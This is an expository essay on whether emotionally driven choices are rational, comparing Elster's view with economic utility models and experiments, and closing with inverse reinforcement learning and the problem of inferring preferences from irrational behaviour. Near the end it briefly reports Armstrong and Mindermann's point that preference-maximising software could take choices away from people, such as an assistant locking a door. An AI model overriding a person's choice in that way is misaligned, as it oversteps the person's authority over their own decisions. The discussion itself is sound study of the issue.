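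However, the model is cruder than Elster's account. In the hot mode, the user's beliefs make no difference to what they do, so the model has no role for misjudging the odds or cutting a search short. Elster's angry person still responds to incentives, and might attack a weak opponent but run from a strong one.

### Affect and deliberation

A third group of models lets emotion and judgement share control. The idea is old. As Ashraf, Camerer and Loewenstein (2005), in *Adam Smith, Behavioral Economist*, recount, Smith thought in 1759 that the passions drive behaviour directly, but that people can override them by looking at themselves as an "impartial spectator" would. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007), in *The Heat of the Moment*, turned a similar idea into a formal model, which they developed further with Sudeep Bhatia in *Modeling the interplay between affect and deliberation* (2015). In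 its basic form, the person chooses the act x that maximises:

V(x) = U(x) − h × [M(x*) − M(x)]

U is how good the act is in the person's deliberate judgement. M is how strongly their emotions favour it, and x* is the act their emotions favour most. The bracket measures how far the person departs from what emotion alone would make them do. The factor h is the cost of each unit of that departure, and h is higher when the person's willpower is low or when stress or another task occupies their mind.

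Suppose someone is deciding how harshly to answer an insult, on a scale from 0 to 10. They judge 2 to be right, so U is −(x − 2)². Their anger inclines them towards 8, so M is −(x − 8)². If h is 0.5, the best compromise is 4. If tiredness raises h to 2, the best compromise rises to 6. The person answers more harshly when tired, although they are no angrier and still judge 2 to be right.

This captures something that a single ranking of the options leaves out. In *The Puzzle of Synchronic Self-Control and the Divided Mind*, Sripada points out that willpower seems to require a person to want most to give in and also to want most to resist. He resolves the puzzle by dividing motivation into a deliberative and an emotional system. But more emotional influence need not be bad. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* presents a related model, in which cues give a "hot" self more weight, and gives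 the example of a picture of a starving child that prompts a donation.

The formula does not settle whether the tired person has chosen badly, because it can be read in two ways that predict the same answer. If the effort of restraint is as real a cost as a headache, then V measures how well off the person is, and 6 is the right answer. If h only describes how much influence anger has, then U is the better measure, and the person has lost 16 units by answering at 6 instead of 2.

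### Whether any act can count as maximising

Any behaviour maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. Such a function would treat a cashier who miscounts and gives a customer too much change as preferring to do so, even though the cashier made a mistake. Likewise, the fact that some utility function fits an angry person's behaviour is no evidence that the person chose well.

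The theories described here have more content than this because they restrict the function in advance. If smokers had ignored announced taxes, that would have counted against Becker and Murphy's theory. A theory loses its content when an economist adds a new term to explain each awkward result, as when the passer-by gives too much and the economist says their idea of a decent gift rose from 20 to 30. Ainslie's strain of holding back carries the same risk. It explains a hasty act only if there is evidence of the strain apart from the act, such as how much the person would pay for help in waiting.

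Some choices are hard to explain as maximising utility, even with a flexible utility function. Rick and Loewenstein describe a 1993 study in which people were willing to pay slightly more for flight insurance against death from terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, even though the broader policy pays out whenever the narrower one does. Perhaps the word "terrorism" frightened people and they did not think through what the policies covered. An economist could say instead that people enjoy owning a policy with that word on it, but this seems less likely.

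Elster's side can make the same mistake. Someone who calls every angry act they disapprove of "impaired" explains no more than someone who calls every act optimal. Both sides need to say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

### Observations that separate the explanations

It can help to observe whether people pay to restrict their own later choices, whether correct information changes what they do, and whether they reverse their choice after they calm down.

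| Explanation of a rash act | Pays for commitment when calm? | Responds to correct information? | Reverses after cooling off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consistent plan | No | Yes, if it is news | Only if that was the plan |
| Costly temptation | Yes | Not if the facts were already clear | Yes |
| Belief distorted by emotion | Yes, if the person foresees it | Yes, if it gets through | Yes, if the distortion fades |
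| Cue-triggered mistake | Yes | Not while "hot" | Yes |

Demand for commitment is the best evidence against a single consistent plan. Ainslie reports that even pigeons and rats can learn to use devices that do nothing except prevent their own later changes of preference. Elster mentions savers who use Christmas accounts, which pay no interest and do not allow withdrawals before Christmas. Either temptation or mistakes could explain such behaviour, so it does not show that Elster is right about impairment. The absence of such behaviour is even weaker evidence. Loewenstein proposes that people underestimate how much visceral factors will affect them later, and someone who does not expect to lose their temper will not act to prevent it.

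A more direct test for distorted beliefs is to give people better information. Ainslie notes that many of the odd choices psychologists have documented disappear when people think them over or when experimenters explain them, which suggests that they were errors. But a person who knows the facts and doesn't act on them may be impaired in another way. Loewenstein describes cases where better information would not have helped: people with phobias who know that what they fear is harmless, and a former heroin addict who relapsed despite knowing that it would be a disaster.

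Almost every theory allows for reversals after cooling off, so their timing and scope matter more than the fact that they occur. Christensen-Szalanski explained the childbirth results with hyperbolic discounting. Loewenstein replies that some women should then have changed their minds as labour approached, just as the employee changes hers eight hours before the meeting, but none did before labour began. He also argues that hungry people become impatient for food but not for money, whereas a general preference for early rewards should affect both. If he is right, time alone does not explain impatience under strong feeling, which could still be either a change in what people value or a failure to act on their values.

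### The same prediction, different advice

Two theories can predict the same behaviour but have different implications for whether to prevent it. In the earlier example, abstaining is worth 50 to the drug user and taking the drug is worth 45. In Bernheim and Rangel's model, a cue makes the user take it by mistake. An economist could instead assume that the cue causes a craving so painful that abstaining is worth only 30 until the craving passes. The user then takes the drug because 45 is more than 30. Every figure in the table of plans stays the same, so the user still prefers to stay in.

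A user who avoids places with cues could be avoiding either a mistake or a painful craving, so the decision to stay in doesn't show which account is right. Suppose instead that a friend can take the drug away after the cue has appeared. If the user was about to make a mistake, the friend makes the user 5 better off. If the craving is painful and continues without the drug, the friend makes the user 15 worse off. Economists could learn which account is right by asking the user, when not craving the drug, whether they would want the friend to step in.

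Such differences can change how much a government should tax cigarettes. In Becker and Murphy's model, the tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to other people. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* considers smokers who also look ahead, but whose preferences change as temptation gets close. They too smoke less when they hear of a future tax, so that finding does not favour either model. But they also harm themselves in ways they would like to prevent, so the paper estimates that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher. In *From neuroscience to public policy*, Bernheim and Rangel (2005) treat drug use as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake, so a policy that suits one user may harm another who behaves in the same way.

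Calm judgement cannot always be the standard, although it seems the natural one in these cases. A woman who refused anaesthesia in advance but asks for it in labour, for example, has expressed two conflicting preferences. The pain may have overwhelmed her judgement, or it may have taught her something she could not appreciate before. Loewenstein also proposes that people gradually forget how strongly such feelings affected them, so asking her again some months later might not settle the matter.

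## Experiments that hold the payoffs fixed

Someone who is afraid of flying may drive instead, although driving the same distance is much more likely to kill them. Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, use this case to show that an emotion can make a decision worse. An economist could reply that the person would be miserable on the flight, so it is sensible for them to avoid it. Because the fear is about the flight, it could change how much the person values flying as well as how dangerous they think it is.

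### Why unrelated emotions make a cleaner test

Experimenters can avoid this problem by studying incidental emotions, whose cause is unrelated to the choice. For example, they randomly assign participants to watch a frightening film or a dull one, then offer everyone the same gamble. The film doesn't change the prizes or the odds, so the simplest version of the additive model predicts that both groups will choose alike.

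But the film could still change people's tastes. Suppose the choice is between 4 for certain and a 50 percent chance of 10. A calm person takes the gamble, which is worth 5 on average. If a frightened person takes the 4, the reason may be that suspense has become unpleasant enough to lower their utility from the gamble by 1.5, or that the chance of winning now seems only 35 percent. Either way, the gamble is worth 3.5 to them.

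Changes in taste are a real possibility. *Chasing emotional losses* reports that people in samples of 329 and 524 took more risks when they were in a worse mood, and suggests that they were trying to cheer themselves up with a big win. If a win does cheer people up, that is reasonable. But the study measured moods rather than creating them, so something else may have caused both the bad mood and the risk-taking.

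Questions of fact are more informative than gambles here, because nobody's tastes affect how many people die of heart disease.

### Estimates of risk

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave people newspaper stories that put them in a good or a bad mood, and then asked them to estimate how many people die from various causes. Those who read the depressing stories gave higher estimates. The effect was the same whether or not the story resembled the cause of death.

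A sad story about one thing is not evidence about the frequency of another. The two groups should therefore have given about the same estimates, and since they did not, at least one group's beliefs did not fit the evidence. This holds whichever group was closer to the truth, so the argument doesn't rely on the mistaken assumption that unemotional people judge accurately. The result supports Elster's claim about beliefs, at least for mild moods and when little depended on the estimates. The additive model does not explain it, and even the theory that people hold beliefs for pleasure does not help much, since overestimating deaths gives little pleasure.

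Jeremy Yip and Stéphane Côté found further evidence that such effects are mistakes. Lerner and colleagues report that anxiety from an unrelated source affected people's estimates of risk less if they understood emotions well and the experimenters told them where their anxiety came from. If anxiety had only changed their tastes, this information should have made no difference.

Unpleasant emotions differ in how they affect beliefs. In a 1993 experiment that Lerner and colleagues describe, anger about one thing made people more likely to hold individuals responsible for other outcomes in life, while sadness made them more likely to attribute those outcomes to fate or circumstances.

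Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner turned this idea into a general theory, the appraisal-tendency framework. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but frightened people feel uncertain and powerless, whereas angry people feel sure of themselves and in control. Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry these impressions over to unrelated questions. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), they reported that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and avoided them, while angry people were optimistic and sought them out. The pattern appeared both in people prone to these emotions and in people the experimenters had made afraid or angry.

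Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans. The original samples were 75, 601 and 118, and some of the original results had narrowly missed statistical significance. Lu and colleagues asked people how prone they were to each emotion and how their own chances of 23 events, such as developing cancer or getting a good job offer, compared with those of similar people.

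Fearful people were more pessimistic, with a correlation of −0.39 between fear and optimism. Angrier people were slightly more pessimistic too (correlation −0.15), but people prone to anger also tend to be fearful and unhappy. When Lu and colleagues controlled for fear and happiness, each extra point on the four-point anger scale went with 0.22 points more optimism on a scale from −4 to 4 (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.34).

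This average combines different results for good and bad events. Angrier people rated good events as 0.68 points more likely to happen to them, but they also rated bad events as 0.20 points more likely. If the same is true of someone who has just been insulted, they might overrate their chance of winning a fight without underrating their chance of getting hurt.

*Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (Chambers, 2024) reports mixed results from the replication. Its main limitation for this dispute is that it omits the fourth study, in which Lerner and Keltner made people afraid or angry. A bad-tempered person may be right to expect a divorce, so differences between people of different temperaments do not show that emotion has distorted anyone's beliefs. Both the additive model and Elster's view can accommodate such differences.

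### Choices between gambles

There is more evidence on whether unrelated emotions change what people choose, but it is less consistent. Lerner and Keltner used a well-known problem about a disease outbreak, in which people choose between a programme with a certain result and one that might save everybody or nobody. In the replication, each extra point of anger was associated with a 0.42-point stronger preference for the risky programme on a six-point scale, again after allowing for fear and happiness. Fear had no clear relation to this choice.

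Two meta-analyses differ on which emotions affect risk-taking. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision-making under risk and uncertainty* (2022) covers 28 experiments. As Lu and colleagues summarise it, anger made people more willing to take risks, but there was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions had an effect. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) covers 114 effects from 26 articles, all about money. It reports that fear made people slightly more cautious, and that anger, sadness and happiness had no effect on average. The difference may come from the choice of studies, but it suggests that neither the effect of anger nor that of fear is very robust.

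Effects in individual studies can look much larger. *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty* reports an experiment with 176 people. When the experimenters made participants feel guilty, 78 percent made the cautious choice, and when they made participants angry, 70 percent made the risky one.

The largest experiment did not find such an effect. *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking* (2026) had 7,000 participants and followed a detailed plan fixed in advance. Some participants watched film clips chosen to make them calm, happy, afraid, sad, or a mixture of sad, angry and disgusted, and then made risky choices for real money. A control group made the choices without watching anything. The clips had large effects on people's emotions but no significant effect on how much risk they took.

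If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, which would usually be enough to detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. The gap between guilty and angry people in the smaller study was close to one standard deviation. However, the large study did not test guilt. It tested anger, the emotion Elster relies on most, only in combination with sadness and disgust, which might push people in other directions.

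An average can also hide an effect that only some people show. Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, concluded from three experiments and a meta-analysis that anger unrelated to the choice affects men's and women's risk-taking differently. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found that emotions carried over to an unrelated choice only among men. If half the participants are women and they do not react, an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation among men becomes an eighth across the whole sample.

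Masters et al. also found stronger effects when people did not know the odds. This fits the idea that emotions distort beliefs, because someone who knows that the chance is exactly 50 percent has little left to misjudge. A change in how much people enjoy risk should show up even when they know the odds. But people may also dislike not knowing the odds, and an emotion could change how strongly they dislike it. Masters et al. doubt some of the links earlier researchers claimed between particular emotions and risk-taking.

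Some effects are hard to classify as either taste or belief. In *Music-evoked incidental happiness modulates probability weighting during risky lottery choices*, 41 people chose between lotteries while listening to happy music, sad music, random tones or nothing. They took more risks with the happy music. According to the statistical analysis, this was because they gave more weight to the chance of the larger prize, not because they valued money differently. For example, a happy person might value a 50 percent chance of winning 10 at 6, as though the chance were 60 percent, while knowing that it is 50.

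Such a person has no false belief, so this is not quite the failure Elster describes. An economist can write the extra weight into a formula, but the formula would no longer be expected utility, which gives a 50 percent chance a weight of exactly one half. Whether the person has chosen badly depends on whether they would stand by the choice after learning about the extra weight, and the experiment does not show whether they would.

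If passing moods affect investors, they might also move markets. Besides the link between sunshine and share prices, Lerner and colleagues mention that share prices fell in countries whose football team had just been knocked out of the World Cup. Gotsman, Noussair and Qu, in *Emotions and market activity*, tested this directly by showing people virtual-reality videos before they traded in a laboratory market. The videos did not affect prices, but what happened in the market strongly affected how traders felt afterwards. This could explain why traders' emotions and prices often move together, but not the results for sunshine or football, since share prices affect neither.

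The evidence gives little support to the idea that any strong enough film clip will change how people gamble. The simple additive model fits the null results best. These results are less of a problem for Elster than they may seem, because he doesn't claim that every emotion distorts every choice, and someone deciding about a small sum has little reason to rush. But the experiments are weak evidence that emotions impair choice, because the effects have mostly shrunk or disappeared in larger samples.

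### How much anger free riders expect

Elster's experimental example of a distorted belief comes from Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. In their game, each member of a group can contribute money to a project that benefits everyone, and free riders benefit without contributing. Free riders should know roughly how angry they make the others, but Elster points out that they expected more anger than the contributors expressed.

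He found a similar error in a dictator game in which an onlooker could pay to punish the dictator. Recipients overestimated how many onlookers would punish, and their overestimates were larger when the dictator had given them less. Elster conjectures that the free riders erred because of guilt and fear, and the recipients because of anger.

These are systematic errors about facts, so they violate Elster's second condition for rationality. The belief-dependent models described earlier do not explain these errors, because their players judge each other correctly in equilibrium. But the idea that emotion caused the errors is only a conjecture. Nobody varied how guilty or angry the players felt, or asked neutral outsiders to make the same predictions. Outsiders might also have expected too much anger. Fehr and Gächter's questions about anger also concerned imagined situations, in which people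 presumably felt less guilt than real free riders would.

If Elster is right, the error would make it hard to measure guilt from behaviour. Suppose free riding would gain someone 7 units, the true chance of punishment is 30 percent, and punishment would take away 10 units. The prospect of free riding makes this person feel 3 units of guilt, so free riding is worth 7 − 3 − 3 = 1. But if guilt also makes the chance of punishment seem like 50 percent, free riding appears to be worth 7 − 3 − 5 = −1, and the person contributes. An economist who used the true odds would conclude that the person felt more than 4 units of guilt.

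The additive model better handles another puzzling result that Elster mentions. When two players decided simultaneously whether to cooperate, onlookers took an average of 10.05 points from a player who had refused to cooperate with a cooperative partner. When both had refused, each lost only 0.583 points. Neither player could have known what the other would do, so Elster thinks it makes no moral sense to blame a player so much more for refusing when the partner happened to cooperate. But a player who exploits a cooperative partner ends up far ahead. If onlookers dislike unequal outcomes, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, they have a reason to punish that player more without being confused about who is to blame.

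### Time to cool off

Delay experiments let an emotion caused by the choice itself fade while the money at stake stays the same. If anger makes responders in the ultimatum game reject insulting offers, a pause should make them more likely to accept.

Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, tested this with 168 students in Maastricht, who divided 10 euros in pairs. All responders saw the offer at once. Half decided straight away and then filled in a questionnaire. The others filled in the questionnaire first, which took about ten minutes. The topic of the questions, which was favourite colours, puzzles or social justice, made no significant difference.

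In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) ran a much larger experiment online, with 1,250 participants and a delay of 24 hours. Proposers could offer either an equal split or 2 out of 10. Some pairs played for cash and others for lottery tickets, which each gave a small chance of winning 500 euros and were worth one euro on average.

| Offer to the responder | Delay | Rejected without delay | Rejected after delay |
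|---|---|---|---|
| 1 euro (Grimm and Mengel) | 10 minutes | 100% | 34% |
| 2 euros (Grimm and Mengel) | 10 minutes | 84% | 25% |
| 2 euros (Oechssler and colleagues) | 24 hours | 43% | 39% |
| 2 lottery tickets (Oechssler and colleagues) | 24 hours | 28% | 21% |

It seems odd that ten minutes would matter more than a whole day. One reason may be that Grimm and Mengel had only 42 responders in each condition, and only some of them received low offers, so a few people could have changed these percentages a lot. Oechssler and colleagues had 94 low offers in cash and 112 in lottery tickets.

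Another difference is that Grimm and Mengel's responders made their only decision after the pause, whereas the online responders had already decided when they learned, unexpectedly, that they could change their minds. People may not like to admit to themselves that they acted in a temper, so some may have stuck to a decision they would not have made the next day. About 7 percent did not return to the website, and Oechssler and colleagues assumed these people had not changed their minds.

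Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) cite two other experiments that point towards an effect of time. In one, time pressure made people less likely to accept unfair offers. In the other, a compulsory pause made people more likely to accept them, as in Grimm and Mengel's experiment. The effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend heavily on how experimenters create the delay.

These results are a problem for models with fixed tastes, such as Fehr and Schmidt's, because nothing in their formula changes in ten minutes. State-dependent utility can account for them. Suppose someone gets 3 units of satisfaction from rejecting an offer of 2 euros immediately, but only 1 unit from rejecting it ten minutes later. The right choice is then to reject the offer at first but accept it after the delay. Grimm and Mengel ask whether the quick decision or the slow one shows what people really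 prefer.

The experiments also do not test Elster's claim that urgency cuts short the search for evidence. Responders knew the whole offer from the start, and the questionnaire gave them no more information about it. Grimm and Mengel did not hurry the responders who decided first, so they could have waited for their anger to pass. They may have felt an urge to act or seen no reason to wait.

Experimenters could help separate the explanations by asking responders, just after a low offer, what they would decide in ten minutes. A responder who enjoys rejecting the offer now, but correctly predicts that they will want the money later, may simply be paying for revenge. If they wrongly predict that they will be just as angry, they have failed to foresee that the emotion will fade.

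### Sadness and money now

Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber published three experiments in 2013 on whether sadness makes people impatient. They put some participants into a sad mood and others into a neutral one, then offered them choices between money now and more money later. To avoid waiting three months, the typical sad participant would accept 13 to 34 percent less money than the typical neutral one. If the least a neutral person would accept now instead of a larger sum later was 60 dollars, a sad person would accept between 40 and 52.

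Lerner and colleagues tested disgust in two of the experiments. It did not make people more impatient, so the effect of sadness was not due simply to feeling bad. In the third experiment, sadness made getting something immediately more attractive, but it did not make people less patient about delays in general.

This is impatience in Elster's sense, not urgency, because the participants could choose either sum at the same moment and only the date of payment differed. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that emotional people hurry their decisions.

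The result also does not show that sad people chose badly. An economist can say that a treat is worth more to someone who needs cheering up, or that sadness temporarily changes how the person discounts the future. Elster, who does not count impatience as irrational, would largely agree. Sad people still end up with less money, and a person who regrets this once the sadness has passed may have good reason to avoid financial decisions when sad.

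### Predicting one's own behaviour

Emotions can also lead to mistakes when people are not feeling them. Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein studied this in 2006 with sexual arousal. Arousal is closer to hunger than to anger or guilt, but it has similarly strong effects on what people want. They asked 35 male students at Berkeley how they would behave in various sexual situations. The students answered privately on a laptop, either in an ordinary state or while aroused.

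Ariely and Loewenstein asked students, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they did not know. Students in an ordinary state averaged 88, and aroused students averaged 69. When asked whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date had said no, students in an ordinary state averaged 20, and aroused students averaged 45.

State-dependent utility can explain why aroused people want different things, but not why calm people fail to foresee this. In answering the questions about unsafe sex, both the calm and the aroused students described what they would do when aroused. Their answers differed widely, so at least one group was wrong. But nobody observed what the students actually did, and the aroused students may have exaggerated.

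The calm students seem likelier to have been wrong, since they had to imagine a state that the others were in. This would support Loewenstein's proposal that people underestimate strong feelings they are not having. The practical mistake would then happen early, for example when a student leaves home without a condom because he is sure he will not need one. His belief fails Elster's second condition, but he holds it while calm. His later behavior might reflect a change of preference, a loss of control, or both.

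Thirty-five students at one university are a weak basis for general conclusions. In a 2016 experiment with both men and women, Shayna Skakoon-Sparling and colleagues also found that sexually aroused participants were more willing to take sexual risks. This experiment too measured what people said they would do.

### Investors with brain injuries

Researchers can also study people who feel less emotion than usual, instead of adding an emotion. Baba Shiv, Loewenstein, Antoine Bechara and others did this in 2005 with an investment game. Each player started with $20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. A player who lost the toss lost the dollar, and one who won got $2.50 back, so a bet returned $1.25 on average.

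A player who never bet would finish with 20 dollars. Always betting would leave a player with 25 dollars on average, and with less than 20 only about 13 percent of the time. The players included 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, 7 with damage to other brain areas, and 19 people without brain damage.

| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Rounds in which they bet after losing a bet | Average final amount |
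|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotion-related areas | 84% | 85% | $25.70 |
| Damage to other areas | 61% | 37% | $20.07 |
| No brain damage | 58% | 41% | $22.80 |

The patients with damage to emotion-related areas made the most money, but luck exaggerated their advantage. Given their bets and the odds, they should have finished with about $24.20, and each of the other two groups with about $23. The more reliable finding is how often they bet, especially after a loss.

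The result illustrates Pham's point that fear of losses helps players in the Iowa gambling task but costs them money when the risky option pays better.

The healthy players may not have chosen badly, though. Suppose that losing a dollar feels twice as bad as gaining one feels good. A bet is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.25, and someone who wants to avoid the feeling is right to refuse it. In the additive model, these players gave up money to have fewer unpleasant moments, and the patients earned more because losses did not bother them.

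The drop after a loss is harder to explain this way, because losing one toss doesn't make losing the next more likely. Elster could say that a painful loss made the next bet look worse than it was. An economist could reply that the pain made players more sensitive to another loss. Suppose losses normally count for 1.4 times as much as gains, which makes a bet worth 0.05. If a recent loss raises this to 1.6, the bet is worth −0.05, and the player refuses it even though he judges the odds correctly. Asking players how likely they thought they were to win the next toss would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

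The patients' injuries may also have affected more than emotion. If they had the same trouble breaking a habit as some patients in the card game, they would have kept betting after a loss and made money because betting happened to be the better option in every round.

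## Modelling preferences in artificial agents

Engineers face a version of the same dispute when they build software that learns what people want by watching them, because the software has to attribute some behaviour to people's wishes and some to their mistakes. Engineers who give an artificial agent emotion-like states must also decide whether those states should change the agent's goals or how it chooses.

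### Working back from behaviour to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Reward plays the role that utility plays in economics. Reward is easy to specify for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but much harder for scrambling an egg or driving considerately. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from examples of behaviour and infers the reward that the behaviour serves.

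Economists had begun doing much the same thing in the 1980s, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Both fields usually assume partly random choices, like those in the vaccination simulation. If two options have values Q₁ and Q₂, which include later rewards as well as immediate ones, then:

probability of choosing option 1 = 1/(1 + e^(−α(Q₁ − Q₂)))

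A higher α means more reliable choices. Suppose α is 0.2 and a driver takes the scenic road instead of the motorway on 73 percent of trips. The formula gives 73 percent when the scenic road is worth 5 units more, so the software infers that the driver values the view at 5 units more than the extra time. In 2024 a team working on Google Maps applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

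All this assumes drivers know how long each road takes. If a driver takes the scenic road because they wrongly believe it is almost as fast, the software will overestimate how much they like the view.

### One fight, two rewards

In the fight example, backing down is worth 50, winning is worth 100, and the true chance of winning is 40 percent. Suppose a digital assistant sees an insulted person decide to fight.

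| Why the person fights | What fighting seems to be worth | What fighting is worth | Best response by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting back brings 15 units of satisfaction | 55 | 55 | Stay out of it |
| The chance of winning seems to be 60 percent | 60 | 40 | Point out the true odds |

An assistant that prevents the fight makes the person 5 units worse off if they enjoy hitting back, whereas one that helps them fight makes them 10 units worse off if they have misjudged the odds.

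Watching more fights of this kind may not help. Suppose the second person overestimates the chance of winning by 15 percentage points instead of 20. Fighting then seems worth 55 to both people, and with an α of 0.2 both fight 73 percent of the time. Different odds don't help either, because if the true chance of winning is p, the first person values fighting at 100p + 15 and the second at 100(p + 0.15), which is the same.

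Higher stakes might help the assistant tell whether a person fights because they enjoy hitting back or because they misjudge the odds. Suppose winning is worth 200 and the true chance of winning is 15 percent. A person who enjoys hitting back values fighting at 200 × 0.15 = 30, plus 15 for the enjoyment, or 45 in total, and will fight 27 percent of the time. A person who thinks the chance is 30 percent believes fighting is worth 200 × 0.30 = 60 and will fight 88 percent of the time. If the assistant initially thought the two explanations equally likely, seeing one such fight should make it 77 percent confident that the person has misjudged the odds.

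But this assumes that the satisfaction of hitting back stays at 15 when the stakes double. If it doubles too, fighting is worth 60 to the first person as well, and the assistant learns nothing from doubling the stakes.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how the person chooses, including biases and false beliefs. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always pick a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour.

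More data cannot solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the software already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. If people choose well, however, watching them in enough different environments can reveal their reward function, apart from differences that don't matter.

The obvious reply is that software should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Some absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

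| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the angry person |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward | Always 0 | They want nothing and fight anyway |
| Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | They want to do exactly what they do |
| Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever they do, 0 for anything else | They want to do anything else and always fail |

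The reward function in the second row makes any act count as maximising. The third row is an instance of a more general problem. If we take any sensible explanation and reverse both the reward function and the planner, so that the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best, the predicted behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. So we cannot use simplicity to tell whether someone wants to win fights or wants to lose them but acts in the way least likely to achieve that.

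Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and it depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

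"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that software needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it can't learn these from observation alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

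Elster's requirement that beliefs fit the evidence could be one such assumption, and so could Becker's assumption that people are effective at pursuing whatever they want. The result favours neither, but it does mean that an economist who works only from choices cannot use them to prove that people choose well. Asking people what they believe and want is a reasonable alternative, but their answers are also behaviour, so the software has to assume that the answers are mostly sincere.

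Examining an agent's internal workings can also help identify its preferences, because the same act can serve opposite rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which Bob can beat only if he has both of the remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want to win money and be judging from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging from his confidence that he is ahead.

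If Alice were a computer program, one could check whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only after establishing that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards. A human brain would be even harder to check because it has no labels.

An assistant with the right reward function could still be a problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if people choose badly, software that maximises their reward has an incentive to take the choice away from them. An assistant certain that anger has made someone overestimate their odds would calculate that locking the door gains that person 10 units of reward.

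### Building known errors into the inference

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) tried to infer preferences while allowing for specific errors. Their simulated people can hold false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward delayed by d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its size. Some foresee that their preferences will change and others do not. Software estimates a person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness together.

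The test cases are walks through a small simulated town. In one, Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Her route makes more sense if she preferred the café and did not foresee the temptation than if she simply wanted doughnuts, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the shop, which suggests that she did foresee the temptation.

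In another case, a person eats at the doughnut shop on two days out of three and at the café on the third. Software that assumes people choose well apart from random slips infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' software gave a 59 percent probability that the person preferred the café, and 54 percent of the 50 human judges who saw the same walks agreed. The 95 percent interval for the judges runs from about 47 to 61 percent, so they may have been evenly split, but they clearly did not assume that people prefer whatever they choose most often.

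Evans and colleagues recognise that human judges are a questionable standard. If most people wrongly think that anyone who is angry has lost their judgement, software that gives the same answer will be wrong too.

The same method could include the effects of anger, as the calculation with the higher stakes does, but the modeller would first have to specify how anger might distort choices. Elster suggests several ways, such as making people overestimate the odds or stop searching too soon. The experiments with film clips and delays have not established how large these effects usually are.

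*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) identified an easier case, in which people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence and the software needs to learn only how they trade off two kinds of mistake. For example, a walker who runs whenever the chance that someone is following exceeds 10 percent treats ignoring a real follower as 9 times as bad as running from nothing. Uncertainty makes this trade-off easier to learn, and the software can learn it exactly even from some people who do not choose optimally.

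Fear could still mislead the software if it distorts every estimate in the same direction. If fear triples the walker's estimate of the odds, the walker starts running when the true odds are 1 to 27. Software that assumed the walker's estimates were accurate would infer that the walker considers ignoring a follower 27 times as bad as a false alarm, mistaking a distorted belief for a strong preference.

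### What work in 2025 and 2026 adds

Recent methods can handle much larger problems but still need assumptions. Rawat and Rust explain that an observer cannot recover both rewards and beliefs from behaviour without assuming something about one of them. Many methods assume that people's beliefs are correct. In the fight example, software that makes this assumption has to attribute the fight to a taste for hitting back. The additive model handles emotion in the same way.

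Conversely, researchers can assume that the reward is known and infer beliefs from it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Axel Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers simply want to win the game. This let them infer how likely the servers thought they were to win with each kind of serve, and they concluded that distorted beliefs explained the servers' poor choices. The method works because hardly anyone doubts what a professional server wants, but it is much less clear what an insulted person wants.

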